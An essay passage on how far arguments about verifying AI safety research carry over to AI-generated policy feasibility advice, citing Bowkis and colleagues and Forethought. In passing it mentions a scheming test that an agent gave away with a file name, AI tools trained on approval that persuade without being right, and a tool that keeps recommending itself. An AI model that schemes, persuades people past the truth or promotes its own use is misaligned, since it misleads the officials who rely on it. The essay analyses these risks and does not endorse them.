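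### Which steps carry over to policy

Bowkis and colleagues write about AI systems that might one day be more capable than people, where one wrong safety assessment could be catastrophic. But several steps of their argument also apply to policy work. Feasibility judgments lack clear criteria, experts have a poor record on many political questions, and policy offices tend to use general-purpose models trained partly on human approval.

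Reviewers may also miss AI mistakes that are unfamiliar to them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it. The system that answered a question about Virginia with a bill from West Virginia made the same kind of mistake. A feasibility memo might also count the vote of a senator who has just lost an election, even though the rest of the memo reads as if an experienced aide wrote it.

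Shared errors could matter even more in policy than in research. If 40 congressional offices ask 40 advisers whether a bill can pass, some advisers will overestimate its chances and others will underestimate them. But if all 40 offices ask the same model and it underestimates the bill's chances, the bill may die for lack of sponsors. The concern about arguments that no human can follow seems less relevant for now, since legislators have to explain their votes in public.

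The biggest difference is the chance to correct mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues say that in most fields later research or experience exposes errors that reviewers missed, but that alignment lacks a safe way to learn from failure. They add that this process works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Policy mistakes can only sometimes be corrected. South Africa withdrew its draft 16 days after publishing it, before it had bound anyone. US officials have repeatedly amended the chip export controls but still can't agree on what the controls achieved. Some consequences also remain after a law is repealed, such as an accident that a weak safety rule failed to prevent.

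Another problem with feasibility advice is that offices discover only some of its errors. Suppose an AI assesses 100 proposals, calls 40 feasible and 60 infeasible, and is wrong about a fifth of each group. The office pursues the 40, and eight of them fail. It drops the 60 and never learns that 12 of them would have passed. If the office then switches to a model that would have rejected the eight failures, the new model may be more pessimistic but no more accurate.

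The office could correct for this by choosing six of the 60 rejected proposals at random and pursuing them anyway. On these numbers, about one would pass. Each attempt may take a year of staff time, so this makes more sense for small amendments than for major bills.

### The case for optimism

Human strategists' advice is hard to verify too. When an adviser recommends that a president drop a bill, there is no more evidence to check the advice against than if an AI had recommended it, yet officials have relied on such advisers for centuries. An AI may also be easier to test. It can answer 500 forecasting questions in an afternoon, then answer them again with the names changed or the user's preferred conclusion reversed, which few senior advisers would agree to do. On this view, an office should hold an AI to the same standard as the adviser it would otherwise use, and use the AI where it does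 better.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands from an AI proof that no person could provide. It is a weaker reason to hand over the work. People in an office know more about a long-serving adviser's motives and typical mistakes than about an AI's, and an AI's errors can appear in many offices at once. The adviser also has the advantage on questions that depend on private information, while the AI has it on questions that depend on reading a thousand documents.

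In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is hopeful about tools that help people find out what is true. It expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of building these tools, so that anyone with enough computing power could develop strong versions quickly. Its most encouraging case is forecasting, because developers can score forecasts against outcomes and a good tool can earn trust by building a public record.

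Forethought is much less confident about conceptual research, where people are poor judges of whether an idea has clarified a problem or just feels satisfying. Training on their reactions could produce tools that persuade people without leading them to the truth. Using other AIs as judges leads to a regress, because someone has to make sure that the first judge's small errors shrink rather than grow as the process continues. Forethought does not claim to have a solution and calls for research on training methods that would reliably lead towards the truth.

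It also warns that people may rely on a mediocre tool because it arrived first, and that such a tool could keep recommending itself. One of its proposals is that public-interest groups that can't afford to build the best tools publish evaluations of other developers' tools. For political advice, such a group could start with the Congress that opens in January 2027. It could collect dated forecasts on the same bills from several models and several human advisers, keep them private until the votes, and publish every score, including those of the advisers who usually decline to be tested.
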